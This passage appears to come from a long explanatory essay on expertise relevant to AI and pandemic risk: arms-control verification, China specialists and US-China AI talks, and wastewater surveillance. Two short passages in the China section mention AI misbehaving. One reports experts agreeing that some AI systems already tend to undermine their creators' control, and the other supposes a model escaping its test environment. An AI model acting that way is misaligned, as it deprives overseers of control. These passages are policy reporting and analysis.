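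A new working group has been trying to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention since 2023. It decides by consensus, and CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had objected in recent sessions, while the United States questioned the words "legally-binding" in August. By the end of that month, delegates had provisionally agreed 93.5 percent of the draft report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). That figure overstates their progress, because any state may withdraw its agreement to those parts if the whole text fails. The UN disarmament office's page *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention* lists the last session for 7 to 11 December 2026. Agreement at that session would still not create an inspectorate, because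 the main new bodies in the draft would deal with scientific advice and international cooperation, and the verification passages describe what further discussions might cover.

### Which of these do AI chips resemble?

| | Nuclear material | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What can inspectors count? | Kilograms of uranium and plutonium | Declared factories, munitions and chemicals | Very little, since a small sample can grow | Chips, and the electricity they use |
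| How common is civilian use? | Limited mostly to reactors and research | Very common | Very common | Very common |
| What can outsiders detect? | Radiation and large plants | Some plants, and traces in samples | Little without entering a laboratory | Large data centres, but no radiation |
| Who checks? | IAEA | OPCW | Nobody | No international body |

Chips have the most in common with nuclear material. Few companies can make the best ones, inspectors could count them, and training a leading model takes thousands of them in buildings that use a lot of power. The draft AI treaty would gather chips into monitored centres. Its drafters expect this to be easy to verify for large data centres, because intelligence agencies probably know where those are. Smaller groups of chips would be much harder to find. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that border guards can detect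 nuclear material by its radiation, but smuggled chips don't emit any.

The chemical weapons regime is a closer model for dealing with business. Most buyers of chips are legitimate, as are most buyers of chemicals used in both pesticides and nerve agents, and companies in both industries have trade secrets to protect from inspectors. The OPCW's long experience of inspecting private factories would be useful to anyone designing inspections of data centres.

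Biology is the least encouraging comparison for AI. A finished AI model is a file, so a thief can copy it, much as a microbiologist can grow a culture, and the owner may not notice. The same chips can also run both harmless and dangerous programs. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that existing arms control depends on physical measurements that independent experts can check, and that AI has no comparable method for detecting harm in advance. Research into the inner workings of models has not yet produced evidence that the whole field would accept.

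Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more hopeful. They concede that many ideal technical checks do not exist yet, but argue that greater access, such as physical inspection of data centres, can often take their place. This is plausible for counting a company's chips but less so for judging what a model can do, and rival governments would have to grant more access than Iran now allows the IAEA. An AI treaty would also have trouble setting a significant quantity. The physics of plutonium does not change, but the compute needed for a given ability falls as training methods improve, so negotiators would have to keep lowering the figure.

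### How arms control became a field of expertise

In the early 1950s, most public discussion of nuclear weapons concerned disarmament, which meant abolishing or deeply reducing them. A group of American scientists and strategists instead assumed that the United States and the Soviet Union would remain armed enemies, and asked how the two could still make war less likely. Many of them worked at Harvard, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) or RAND, a think tank with close ties to the US Air Force.

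Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, traces how this group's ideas became a treaty. He calls the group an epistemic community, which Haas (1992) defines in *Introduction*, the opening essay of the same journal issue, as a network of professionals whose recognised expertise gives them authority on a policy question. Nobody had experienced a nuclear war between two nuclear-armed states, so political leaders had little except theories and models to guide them, and the experts supplied these.

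The community took shape within a few years. In 1957 scientists from both blocs began meeting unofficially at the Pugwash conferences. In 1958 Eastern and Western experts met in Geneva to work out how to detect nuclear tests. Three books published in 1961 became standard texts, including *Strategy and Arms Control* by the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin. The same year, Jerome Wiesner, an MIT engineer who belonged to the group, became President Kennedy's science adviser, and Congress created an Arms Control and Disarmament Agency.

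Their least intuitive idea was that missile defences could make war more likely. A country whose defences were too weak to stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles its enemy had left after being hit first, so it would have more reason to attack early in a crisis. Soviet leaders did not accept this at first. At a 1967 summit, Premier Alexei Kosygin told the Americans he saw nothing wrong with defending one's own people. But American scientists kept making the argument to Soviet colleagues, formal talks began in 1969, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited each side to two defensive sites.

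Adler gives good reason to think that experts shaped what the two governments negotiated about. Without the theory, it would have been strange to ask for a ban on defences. He also found that the community consisted of several factions united mainly against common rivals, so experts apparently do not need to agree on everything to have influence. These experts still needed politicians to choose their ideas over other people's.

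It is harder to say whether the treaty would have happened without them. Missile defences were expensive and worked badly, and the Soviet arsenal was catching up with the American one, so both governments had other reasons to limit defences. A study of one success cannot show how many equally able groups failed. The treaty also does not prove that the theory behind it was correct. Both supporters and critics of the theory can explain why no nuclear war took place, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

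A link post about *The emergence of cooperation* on the Effective Altruism Forum concludes that expert communities can greatly influence powerful institutions "through strategic action", and compares the early arms controllers with the forum's own community. Adler's case supports the claim that such influence is possible, but doesn't show how likely it is. Conditions have also changed since the 1960s, when governments owned the weapons and paid for most of the research. Private companies now employ many of the people who best understand advanced AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that AI researchers look to this history for lessons about norms, transparency and expert communities, especially where formal verification seems out of reach.

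### Does security training exaggerate rivalry?

Critics often object that people trained in security studies treat every problem as a contest and all information as secret. Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver, two security studies scholars, developed the related idea of "securitisation": when leaders present an issue as a threat to survival, they can win support for secrecy and emergency powers that the public would otherwise question.

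The habit of secrecy could do real damage in an outbreak. If doctors reported a cluster of unexplained pneumonia, a security adviser might want to keep the pathogen's genetic sequence confidential until she knew whether someone had released the pathogen. An epidemiologist would want to publish the sequence that day so that laboratories everywhere could start making tests. The same caution might stop a government from telling a rival about a dangerous flaw in both countries' AI systems.

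Rivalry already affects modest measures. In August 2026 BWC delegates argued over one sentence about the Tianjin guidelines, a voluntary code of conduct for scientists that a Chinese university helped write. The United States wanted to delete the sentence, Iran proposed that the group merely "take note" of the guidelines, and China would accept nothing weaker than "acknowledge". But the delegates were following their governments' instructions, so the episode is poor evidence of how security courses affect people.

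Defenders of the field reply that it also produced arms control, a form of cooperation between enemies. Students who understand the security dilemma know that a rival's preparations may come from fear, so they should be slower to assume aggression. Defenders add that some threats are real. The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after promising to have none, and officials who relied on good faith would have missed it.

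The reply is convincing for treaties, where cheating is the central problem and verification lets governments cooperate without trusting each other. It is much weaker for natural outbreaks and accidents, which have no opponent to deter or outwit. A health ministry that puts a security specialist in charge of its pandemic plan should at least let an epidemiologist overrule her on when to publish.

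### How people acquire the field

The usual academic route into security studies is a one- or two-year master's degree. King's College London, Sciences Po in Paris and Georgetown University in Washington all offer one, and George Mason University in Virginia has programmes in biodefence. Students learn the history of strategy, the theories behind ideas such as deterrence, and how to write a short assessment from incomplete evidence. Few of these courses would teach someone to measure plutonium or evaluate an AI model.

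A doctorate takes several more years and matters mainly for research and university posts. Adler's curriculum vitae (2020) shows one such path. After a postdoctoral year at Berkeley, he was a research fellow on Harvard's Avoiding Nuclear War Project from 1987 to 1989, and he later published his article on arms controllers. The community he described had formed partly at Harvard, so the fellowship probably gave him good access to its members and may have made him more sympathetic to them.

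Inspectors generally start in technical fields rather than security studies. The IAEA and the OPCW need people who already know nuclear engineering, chemistry or munitions, and then train them in inspection. OPCW members have also asked its director-general to consider geographical and gender balance in appointments, so a candidate's nationality can matter. In biological arms control, the BWC's support unit has only four posts, too few to sustain a profession, and most specialists work for foreign ministries, defence laboratories, universities or small non-profits. Richard Guthrie, for example, writes the CBW Events reports, which are daily accounts of BWC meetings for both delegates and outsiders.

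Think tanks hire people with master's degrees as research assistants and analysts, who write papers and organise meetings between officials and scientists. UNIDIR (2026), the United Nations' research institute on disarmament, held two such meetings alongside the August talks, on how science could support the convention and how to design a lasting body for scientific advice. Working scientists can enter the field this way without a security degree. Contributors to the International Science Council's *Strengthening compliance and verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025) came from institutions in Egypt, Turkey and Uganda, among other countries.

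Fellowships give people a shorter introduction. The Scoville Fellowship places recent graduates with arms-control and security organisations in Washington for several months, and a United Nations programme trains young diplomats in disarmament. The EU funds the Youth for Biosecurity Fellowship, which teaches young scientists from the global South about the BWC online and in person. Its 2025 group included one fellow from Iraq and one from Jordan. The BWC's support unit also brings more established specialists to Geneva. It helped 33 experts from developing countries attend the August session.

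Military and intelligence service teaches things that universities can only describe, such as how commanders make decisions with little time and how analysts handle a source who may be lying. However, much of the work is secret and usually requires a security clearance. Someone who leaves for a think tank may be unable to show a new employer anything she wrote, and will have to prove her skill as an analyst again through public work.

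## What does knowledge of China and its relations with the West contribute?

A strategist who understands the security dilemma may still not know what a particular government intends. In advanced AI that government is most often China's, and Chinese laboratories and health authorities also matter a great deal for pandemics. People with China expertise read and translate official documents, assess laboratories, advise negotiators, run unofficial talks and work inside Chinese institutions. Many of the mistakes they prevent are mundane, such as treating a provincial official's newspaper article as national policy or approaching the wrong institute.

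### Reading and translating official documents

How much a Chinese document matters depends on who issued it. In July 2024 the Communist Party's Third Plenum, a leadership meeting that sets economic and social goals for the next five years, called for an "AI safety supervision and regulation system". *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment study, compares this decision with two later texts. The official explainer mentioned risks to employment, privacy and "the norms of international relations". An article in the *People's Daily*, the party's main newspaper, went further, calling for research on keeping large general-purpose models controllable, but its author was an official from Jiangsu Province. Someone who found only the article might report that China's leaders had resolved to control dangerous AI.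 The decision did not specify the risks, although it listed the goal alongside pandemics and cybersecurity.

The Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) can also cause confusion because it means both "safety" and "security". According to Singer and colleagues, the *anquan* assessments in China's 2023 rules for generative AI mainly serve to prevent politically sensitive content, but an English reader who sees "safety assessment" may picture tests of whether a model helps people build weapons. In biology, the word covers both biosafety and biosecurity. China's law on the subject, in force since 2021, deals with outbreaks, laboratory accidents, human genetic data and biological weapons, so a diplomat who proposes "biosecurity" talks has to specify which of these she means.

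Translation into Chinese can fail too. 80,000 Hours' 2018 guide, *Improving China-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks*, describes some early attempts. One proposed translation of "existential risk", 生存危机, differs by one character from 生化危机, the Chinese title of the video game *Resident Evil*. The first translation of "effective altruism", the movement 80,000 Hours helped to start, implied a great deal of self-sacrifice and sounded like a foreign political ideology.

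Language models now translate Chinese well, so access to Chinese texts depends less on fluent readers than it did in 2018. Users can also ask a model to explain the two meanings of *anquan*, "safety" and "security". But they still have to suspect that the term is ambiguous, and to know that a plenum decision carries more authority than a newspaper article.

### Assessing Chinese laboratories

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model good enough to shake financial markets. Readers of the Chinese business press had some warning. In July 2024 the news site 36Kr had published a long interview in which the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said his problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. An official who administers export controls would want to know about this complaint, though it does not prove that the controls work.

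It is harder to judge how seriously a laboratory takes safety. Several Chinese institutions test models, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Some tests check for output that China considers harmful to its national image, while others check whether a model would advise a user on making dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues caution that the quality and nature of these tests is sometimes unclear. An outsider might credit a laboratory with testing for weapons knowledge when it tested for politically embarrassing output, or might dismiss all Chinese testing as censorship and overlook SALAD-Bench, a Chinese-built set of test questions that covers chemical, biological and nuclear threats.

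### How China acquired a counterpart to the AI safety institutes

In November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park, Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models. Britain had invited China to the summit despite considerable criticism. By February 2025 ten jurisdictions had such an institute or something like it. That month, at the AI summit in Paris, Chinese experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) and described it as China's version of an AI safety institute. Singer and colleagues reconstructed its origins from dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and party documents.

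They credit a small group of policy entrepreneurs, people who use their position and contacts to promote an idea until a government takes it up. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, and in 2024 he received a public letter of praise from President Xi Jinping. The same year he told a conference in Shanghai that humans would "be eliminated" by AI if they did nothing. His Tsinghua colleague Xue Lan advises the State Council, China's cabinet, and chaired the committee that produced a 2021 set of ethical norms calling for AI to stay under human control. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, runs a Tsinghua centre that holds talks with American think tanks. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences has briefed the UN Security Council on AI and signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI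 with pandemics and nuclear war.

The group began without an official plan. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists responded warmly when the American physicist Max Tegmark raised the idea of a Chinese institute. Some people took the plenum decision in July as a sign that the leadership might be receptive. Over the next few months, rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai set up institutes, and websites appeared claiming to represent a national one. Zeng had announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" and later led Beijing-AISI, which serves only the city. A foreign government looking for a partner that autumn could easily have picked the wrong organisation. The eventual compromise was a network of existing institutions, which spared the government from choosing between the rivals.

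The Chinese name of the association launched in Paris, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, means "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". It puts development before safety, whereas the English name puts safety first. Zeng had shown the Chinese name on a slide at the United Nations in September 2024, five months before the launch. Someone who read Chinese could therefore connect the network on the slide with the association, though they looked like different bodies to an English reader.

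The outsider might also have misunderstood what the association does. It represents China abroad and advises the government, and it shows few signs of testing models itself. A British official who wanted joint tests would probably have needed to approach one of CnAISDA's member institutions instead. Still, quite a lot was available in English. Fu discussed the launch in the *South China Morning Post*, and Yao and Xue had signed English-language warnings. An outsider could learn from English sources who was worried about AI, but much less about how much authority those people had in China.

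Even China specialists as good as Singer and colleagues could not establish the association's exact relationship with the government, and they were puzzled that it included an industrial-development centre with little connection to AI. They think the government backed the association mainly to take part in global discussions, and less because it feared catastrophe. This weakens the claim that experts persuaded the state, which may have wanted a representative anyway. This also matters to negotiators, because a government with this motive will gladly attend meetings but may resist limits on its companies.

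### Advising negotiators

A China adviser helps a negotiating team largely by knowing who its counterparts are and what they have the power to promise. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. They resumed in September 2026 with what Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) calls the two countries' first AI dialogue within their trade talks. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it. He Lifeng's responsibilities are economic, while the Cyberspace Administration writes many of China's AI rules and the armed forces answer to a party commission that Xi Jinping chairs. An adviser would therefore warn the Americans that He Lifeng could not commit the Chinese military to anything on his own.

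Xi visited Washington later that month, and each government then published its own account. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" that would meet again "by November", and China's State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" that would meet again "in November". Both governments promised a channel for reporting AI incidents. President Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports the White House's claim that both leaders had agreed to use that name, but the State Council kept to "AI". A translator who rendered the American term literally would lead Chinese readers to think the talks concerned only future machines far beyond human ability.

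Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that nobody had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. During that week, the United States issued its rule on remote access to chips, and two Chinese ministries objected.

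Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent then announced that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI, but his wording varied. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he refers first to "any military decisions" and then to "major military" actions. A defensive gun that fires at incoming missiles without waiting for an operator would break the first version but not the second. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contained the agreement. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) relays the Chinese account, in which Xi called more generally for AI to remain "under human control".

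*中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, gave 27 November as the date of the next round. (Taiwan and mainland China use different words for AI, 人工智慧 and 人工智能, so a search for one can miss the other.) But in early December, Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* described the status of the dialogue and the incident channel as unclear. Citing the *South China Morning Post*, it added that Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on the subject in Shenzhen.

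The US and Chinese militaries had made more progress. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that a group on crisis communications met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and one on unsafe encounters at sea met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. The two militaries were still working on a memorandum about preventing accidents. Trump and Xi planned to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

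### Unofficial talks and work inside Chinese institutions

Track-two dialogues are unofficial talks between experts from rival countries, who can explore ideas their governments are not ready to endorse. The best-known talks of this kind on AI are the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which Yao helps to convene. Participants at the 2025 meeting in Shanghai agreed that some AI systems already show an ability and a tendency to undermine their creators' attempts to control them.

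An organiser needs to know whom a participant can reach. Chinese academics often carry policy ideas to the leadership, and university presidents are generally party officials, so a professor may be better placed to pass on a message than her title suggests. The organiser also needs to invite people who disagree. Gao Wen, who directs a large state laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national AI advisory committee, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount" and that regulators should not curb progress over any single worry. A Western expert who had met only Yao and Xue would have a poor idea of how Chinese AI scientists see the matter.

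At the same forum, Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, proposed that the two countries align their definitions of an AI accident and decide which incidents they must report. Unofficial talks are well suited to this. Suppose an American model escapes its test environment and a Chinese model gives thousands of users dangerous medical advice. Unless experts have already agreed which of these counts as an incident, one government might send an alert that the other considers trivial, and later receive no alert when it expects one.

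People who work inside a Chinese institution learn more about how decisions are made and gain some direct influence. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that convenes safety discussions, had a staff member on the writing team of the *International AI Safety Report*. Foreigners can also work in Chinese institutions. Gilad Abiri, a legal scholar who has taught at a Peking University law school, wrote *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) for Caixin, a leading Chinese business outlet, on what the Chinese and US governments should discuss next. He proposed duties for developers to meet before they release a system.

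Such work can backfire without local knowledge. 80,000 Hours warned in its 2018 guide that the Chinese government is often wary of non-governmental groups that seek grassroots change, and that an organisation could hardly recover from being blacklisted. It advised against public campaigns and favoured a small number of strong connections with Chinese experts. Safety researchers at Chinese AI companies, like those at companies in California, face the question of whether their work makes the company's models safer or mainly helps it build them faster.

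### Pathogens and outbreak reports

On 30 December 2019, urgent notices from Wuhan's health commission about "pneumonia of unknown cause" leaked onto Chinese social media. That night ProMED, an outbreak-reporting service, published a machine translation of a Chinese news story about them. The next day the World Health Organization's office in China found a statement on the commission's website. A rough translation was enough to raise the alarm, but institutional knowledge would have helped people interpret the notices, because "pneumonia of unknown cause" was an official category in a surveillance scheme China created after the SARS epidemic of 2003. Wuhan's mayor later said that he had needed authorisation from above to disclose information. An analyst who knew how this system worked would not have taken silence from Beijing as reassurance.

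Personal contacts also mattered. The Shanghai virologist Zhang Yongzhen had sequenced the virus by 5 January, and on 11 January his Australian colleague Edward Holmes published the sequence with his agreement. Laboratories could then begin designing tests and vaccines. On 12 January, the authorities closed Zhang's laboratory for "rectification". A foreign scientist who asks a Chinese friend for data should understand that the friend may be taking a risk by sharing it.

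Expertise on China cannot replace access to Chinese data and records. The World Health Organization's advisory group on the origins of new pathogens reported in June 2025 that China had not supplied many of the early patients' virus sequences, or the details it had requested about Wuhan's laboratories. In 2023 the US health department barred the Wuhan Institute of Virology from its funding for ten years, after the institute failed to hand over laboratory records from work that American grants had supported. A China specialist could not have forced the institute to release the records, but might have advised the funder to find out whose permission the institute would need to share them, and to obtain copies while the work was under way.

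The United States gave notice in January 2025 that it would leave the World Health Organization a year later. As a result, American and Chinese health officials have fewer routine occasions to meet. This makes informal ties between scientists more valuable, but also leaves those ties with less official protection.

### Cooperation and competition

Advocates of more cooperation argue that China and the West would both suffer if an AI system escaped control or helped someone start a pandemic. Each side may do too little to prevent this because it bears the full burden of its own precautions while everyone shares the benefit. A race for commercial or military advantage makes the problem worse. People who know China well can identify where interests overlap and whom to talk to. A 2025 Chinese government framework for AI gives advocates of cooperation some encouragement, since it acknowledges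 that humans could lose control of AI and that AI could help people misuse biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.

There are good objections. The Chinese leadership's main aim for AI is economic growth, and agreed language about human control requires neither side to give up much. In its current review of China-related AI careers, 80,000 Hours also concedes that a specialist who helps bring about a compromise may end up assisting harmful uses of AI.

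People who put competition first argue that a government should not rely on a rival's restraint when it cannot verify it. Bessent holds that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use. Someone has to check such claims. In November he also said that Chinese companies were ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips because they were trying to build their own supply, though he thought they were "probably many years behind". Few orders could mean either that Chinese industry is struggling or that it no longer needs American chips. An analyst who can read Chinese purchasing notices, company reports and engineers' forums has a chance of telling which.

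The worry that security training exaggerates rivalry applies to this camp too. Chip restrictions meant to slow China also encourage it to build a supply that Washington cannot cut off. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, insists on a favourable balance of power in Asia while denying that the United States seeks China's "strangulation".

Expertise on competing with China has so far been put to clearer use than expertise on cooperating with it. The chip rules bind companies today, whereas the AI dialogue had produced no public procedure by early December. But both camps need the same skill in reading new documents, and a government should be suspicious of any China adviser, hawkish or conciliatory, whose readings always match what her employer expects.

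### How people acquire the skill

The US Foreign Service Institute, which trains American diplomats, allows about 2,200 class hours for an English speaker to reach professional competence in Mandarin, three to four times the roughly 600 to 750 hours it allows for the group of languages that includes French. 80,000 Hours estimates that a student can hold conversations after 6 to 18 months of full-time study, but needs at least several years to learn the formal written language required to read party documents.

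The 2018 guide estimated that university language courses in China cost $300 to $500 a month and living in Beijing or Shanghai about $1,200 a month, or roughly $18,000 to $20,000 a year in total at 2018 prices. Its author reports that he learned two to three times faster than usual by living in China, practising one-to-one and avoiding English. This is one person's experience, but it is consistent with what intensive language schools require of their students.

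Far fewer Americans now take this route. The Institute of International Education counted about 11,600 American students in China in the 2018–19 academic year, 211 in 2021–22, when China had closed its borders, and 469 the year after. The pandemic explains much of the fall, so the lowest figures are not a reliable guide to future numbers. Even so, governments seeking experienced China specialists in the 2030s will have few to choose from.

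Scholarships pay for some of the training. Schwarzman Scholars take a one-year master's degree at Tsinghua. Xue Lan is the programme's dean, and about 80 percent of its students come from outside China. The Yenching programme at Peking University offers more humanities courses and engages more with Chinese literature. Both programmes admit Chinese citizens as well as foreigners and are extremely competitive. Boren Awards fund Americans who study languages that matter to national security, in return for at least a year of federal service. The awards' organisers have listed China as a preferred destination. A year at Tsinghua gives a student useful contacts, but it is too short for a beginner to learn to read a plenum decision.

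### What ties to China can cost

The US government encourages its future employees to study in China, but time spent there may later count against them. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology has suggested that long stays in China, or close and continuing contact with Chinese nationals, can make a security clearance harder to get. 80,000 Hours has heard that even a visit could rule a person out of some Western government jobs. It expects the details to matter, with work for a foreign newspaper in Beijing raising fewer problems than work for an organisation with ties to the Chinese government. It would be wise for someone considering a year in China to first ask people inside the agency they hope to join.

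Choosing an employer in China carries a similar risk. Huawei, SenseTime and Z.ai are under US trade restrictions. A safety researcher who spends two years at one of them may later find it harder to get a US security clearance or join a sensitive project with American partners.

People of Chinese origin face undeserved suspicion. Since 2020 Chinese students have needed security vetting before starting postgraduate work on AI in Britain. The US Justice Department charged several academics of Chinese descent under its China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022. Prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, an American citizen and professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a year after his arrest. Such cases can deter the people who already have the language skills and contacts.

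China also restricts people who build this expertise. In March 2021, in response to Western sanctions, it banned staff of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, Europe's leading think tank on China, from entering the country, so they had to continue their research without visiting. Chinese citizens who study abroad for more than six months may become ineligible for certain public jobs, such as police posts. Foreigners are seldom suited to research posts close to the Chinese government, though a visa introduced in October 2025 gives foreign scientists and engineers more freedom to work in China.

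### From 10 specialists to "sometimes recommended"

80,000 Hours recommended this path with some confidence in 2018. It wanted 10 to 20 people with at least three years of relevant study or residence, including about four working on AI and two on biological risk. It thought at least 30 people would have to try the path to produce them. These figures described what the effective altruism movement needed, so they are of little use for estimating how many China specialists a foreign ministry or health agency could use.

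80,000 Hours is more cautious in its current review of AI work related to China. It now labels the path "sometimes recommended" and expects the median person on it to have little impact. To make a large difference, a specialist would have to be in the right place at the right time and give good advice. AI would also have to bring major dangers or benefits, and coordination would have to be possible but not inevitable. If these four conditions were independent and each had an even chance, the chance of all four holding would be 1 in 16. 80,000 Hours still supports the path for people who suit it, because the rare successes could matter enormously and China expertise is useful in other jobs.

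The change is an imperfect measure of how much prospects have worsened, because the older guide covers all catastrophic risks and the newer one only AI, and 80,000 Hours describes the newer investigation as "shallow" and the older as "medium-depth". But the caution fits events since 2018, as sanctions, vetting and trade restrictions have made it harder to keep both sides' trust. The path looks most sensible for someone who already reads Chinese or would enjoy years of learning it, and who would be content to use it in trade, journalism or public health if no AI post appeared.

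## What do public health, biology and pandemic preparedness contribute?

A China specialist can explain why the Chinese government has withheld genetic sequences of viruses taken from early COVID-19 patients, but it takes virologists and epidemiologists to explain what those sequences could reveal about how the pandemic began. An outbreak is natural if the pathogen passed to people from animals or the environment, and accidental if it escaped from a laboratory or infected someone working there. An outbreak can also be deliberate.

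Investigators often can't tell at first whether an outbreak is natural, accidental or deliberate. In 1984, salmonella sickened 751 people in The Dalles, Oregon. Epidemiologists traced the illness to restaurant salad bars and suspected that food handlers had spread it. About a year later, criminal investigators found a matching strain in the laboratory of a religious commune, whose members had contaminated the food as part of a plan to influence a local election. In 1979, at least 66 people died of anthrax in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, and officials blamed tainted meat. American and Russian scientists later mapped the victims' locations on the likely day of infection and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory.

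Much of the response to an outbreak is the same whatever its cause. Clinicians notice unusual illnesses and treat the patients, epidemiologists work out who is falling ill and how, and virologists identify the pathogen and study how it spreads. Engineers improve ventilation and protective equipment. Regulators decide whether a new test or vaccine is good enough to use, and emergency managers move staff, beds and supplies to where they are needed.

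The work of preventing an outbreak depends on whether its source would be natural, accidental or deliberate. Vets watch for infections in animals that could spread to people. Biosafety officers review experiments before they begin, train laboratory staff and investigate exposures. Police and intelligence officers try to stop attacks, and after an attack they need biologists who can compare strains.

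### An early-warning system, question by question

An early-warning system that sequences sewage or airport samples needs several of these professions at once.

| Question | Who answers it | What makes it hard |
|---|---|---|
| Where should samples come from? | Epidemiologists, disease modellers | Some people rarely travel, see a doctor or live on a sewer |
| What should the laboratory look for? | Virologists, molecular biologists | Cheap tests find only pathogens that somebody has chosen in advance |
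| How much genetic material should it read, and how fast? | Engineers, laboratory managers | Rare viruses take a great deal of reading |
| When does a signal become an alarm? | Computational biologists, statisticians | Small error rates add up over many samples |
| Who may order a response? | Lawyers, health officials, emergency managers | The scientists who see the signal seldom have the power to act on it |

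Sewage testing is useful partly because it can detect infections in people who avoid doctors. The Independent's *CDC studies show value of nationwide wastewater disease surveillance* describes a 30-case measles outbreak in a close-knit Oregon community that did not readily seek health care. Researchers who later tested stored sewage found the virus in samples taken about ten weeks before doctors reported the first cases. Testing the sewage in real time might not have stopped the outbreak, because a positive sample doesn't identify who is infected and officials would still have had to find the patients.

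Most laboratories use PCR, a method that detects chosen genetic sequences. *Metagenomics*, a post by the American biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, compares PCR to searching a document for a word, which fails if the word has changed. According to EIN Presswire's *CDC report notes challenges of using wastewater detection for measles, other viruses*, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) found that wastewater testing had missed a measles strain responsible for about 5 to 10 percent of American cases in 2025. Health officials then released a modified procedure that detected the strain better.

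Metagenomic sequencing reads whatever genetic material is in a sample, so it can reveal a pathogen nobody was looking for. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) notes that it has historically been slower and more expensive than PCR, though costs have fallen. It is expensive because the fragments of interest are so rare. If a new virus supplies one in every 100 million genetic fragments in a city's sewage, a laboratory that reads a billion fragments will find about ten from the virus, while one that reads 10 million will probably find none.

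Sampling at airports offers an earlier look at viruses arriving from abroad. But *Metagenomic sequencing of composite airplane wastewater for surveillance of emerging viruses* (McLaren, 2026) cautions that detection can depend less on whom a programme samples than on how much other microbes obscure the virus. The type of sample also matters. *Multimodal genomic surveillance for respiratory pathogens at four U.S. international airports* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that influenza in airport air largely tracked national clinical data (a correlation of 0.86, where 1 is a perfect match). The virus that causes COVID-19 was found in 98.3 percent of air samples, but its measurements did not correlate significantly with the other sources.

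A statistician has to set the threshold for an alarm. If 1,300 sites each send one sample a week, and one test in a thousand gives a false alarm, the system will produce about 68 false alarms a year. A stricter threshold would save investigators' time but delay the detection of a real outbreak. Delay matters because an outbreak that doubles every four days grows elevenfold while a sample spends two weeks in transit and analysis.

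Responding to an outbreak alarm requires legal authority. In the United States, states and local authorities hold most powers over schools, businesses and quarantine, while the federal government can detain arriving travellers who may carry certain diseases. A CDC scientist who finds a new virus in an aircraft's waste tank can't close a school, so officials need to agree beforehand whom the scientist should call, what evidence that person will need, and what that person can order.

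By 2026 targeted testing had become routine in many places. The Brown University Pandemic Center counts more than 3,000 wastewater monitoring sites in 58 countries. The American national system alone has over 1,300 sites serving 147 million people, under half the population. More than a million arriving travellers have volunteered anonymous samples to the CDC's airport programme, according to dpa-AFX's *1 Mln Air Travelers Participate In CDC Biosurveillance Program* (2026). The programme reported a new influenza variant seven days before anyone else published its sequence.

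Untargeted sequencing is done on a much smaller scale. The American network CASPER has released data from 1,206 sewage samples, collected at 27 sites over two years, in *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the USA* (2026). SecureBio's detection team, formerly the Nucleic Acid Observatory, helps run the network. In Nucleic Acid Observatory (2025), the team announced a grant from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) that included $3.03 million for sequencing sewage and $50,000 in reserve for a rapid response to anything seriously concerning. According to Cooke's *Preparing for the unknown*, such systems also exist only on a small scale in Britain, though some hospitals use them to diagnose fever in returning travellers.

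### Screening DNA orders

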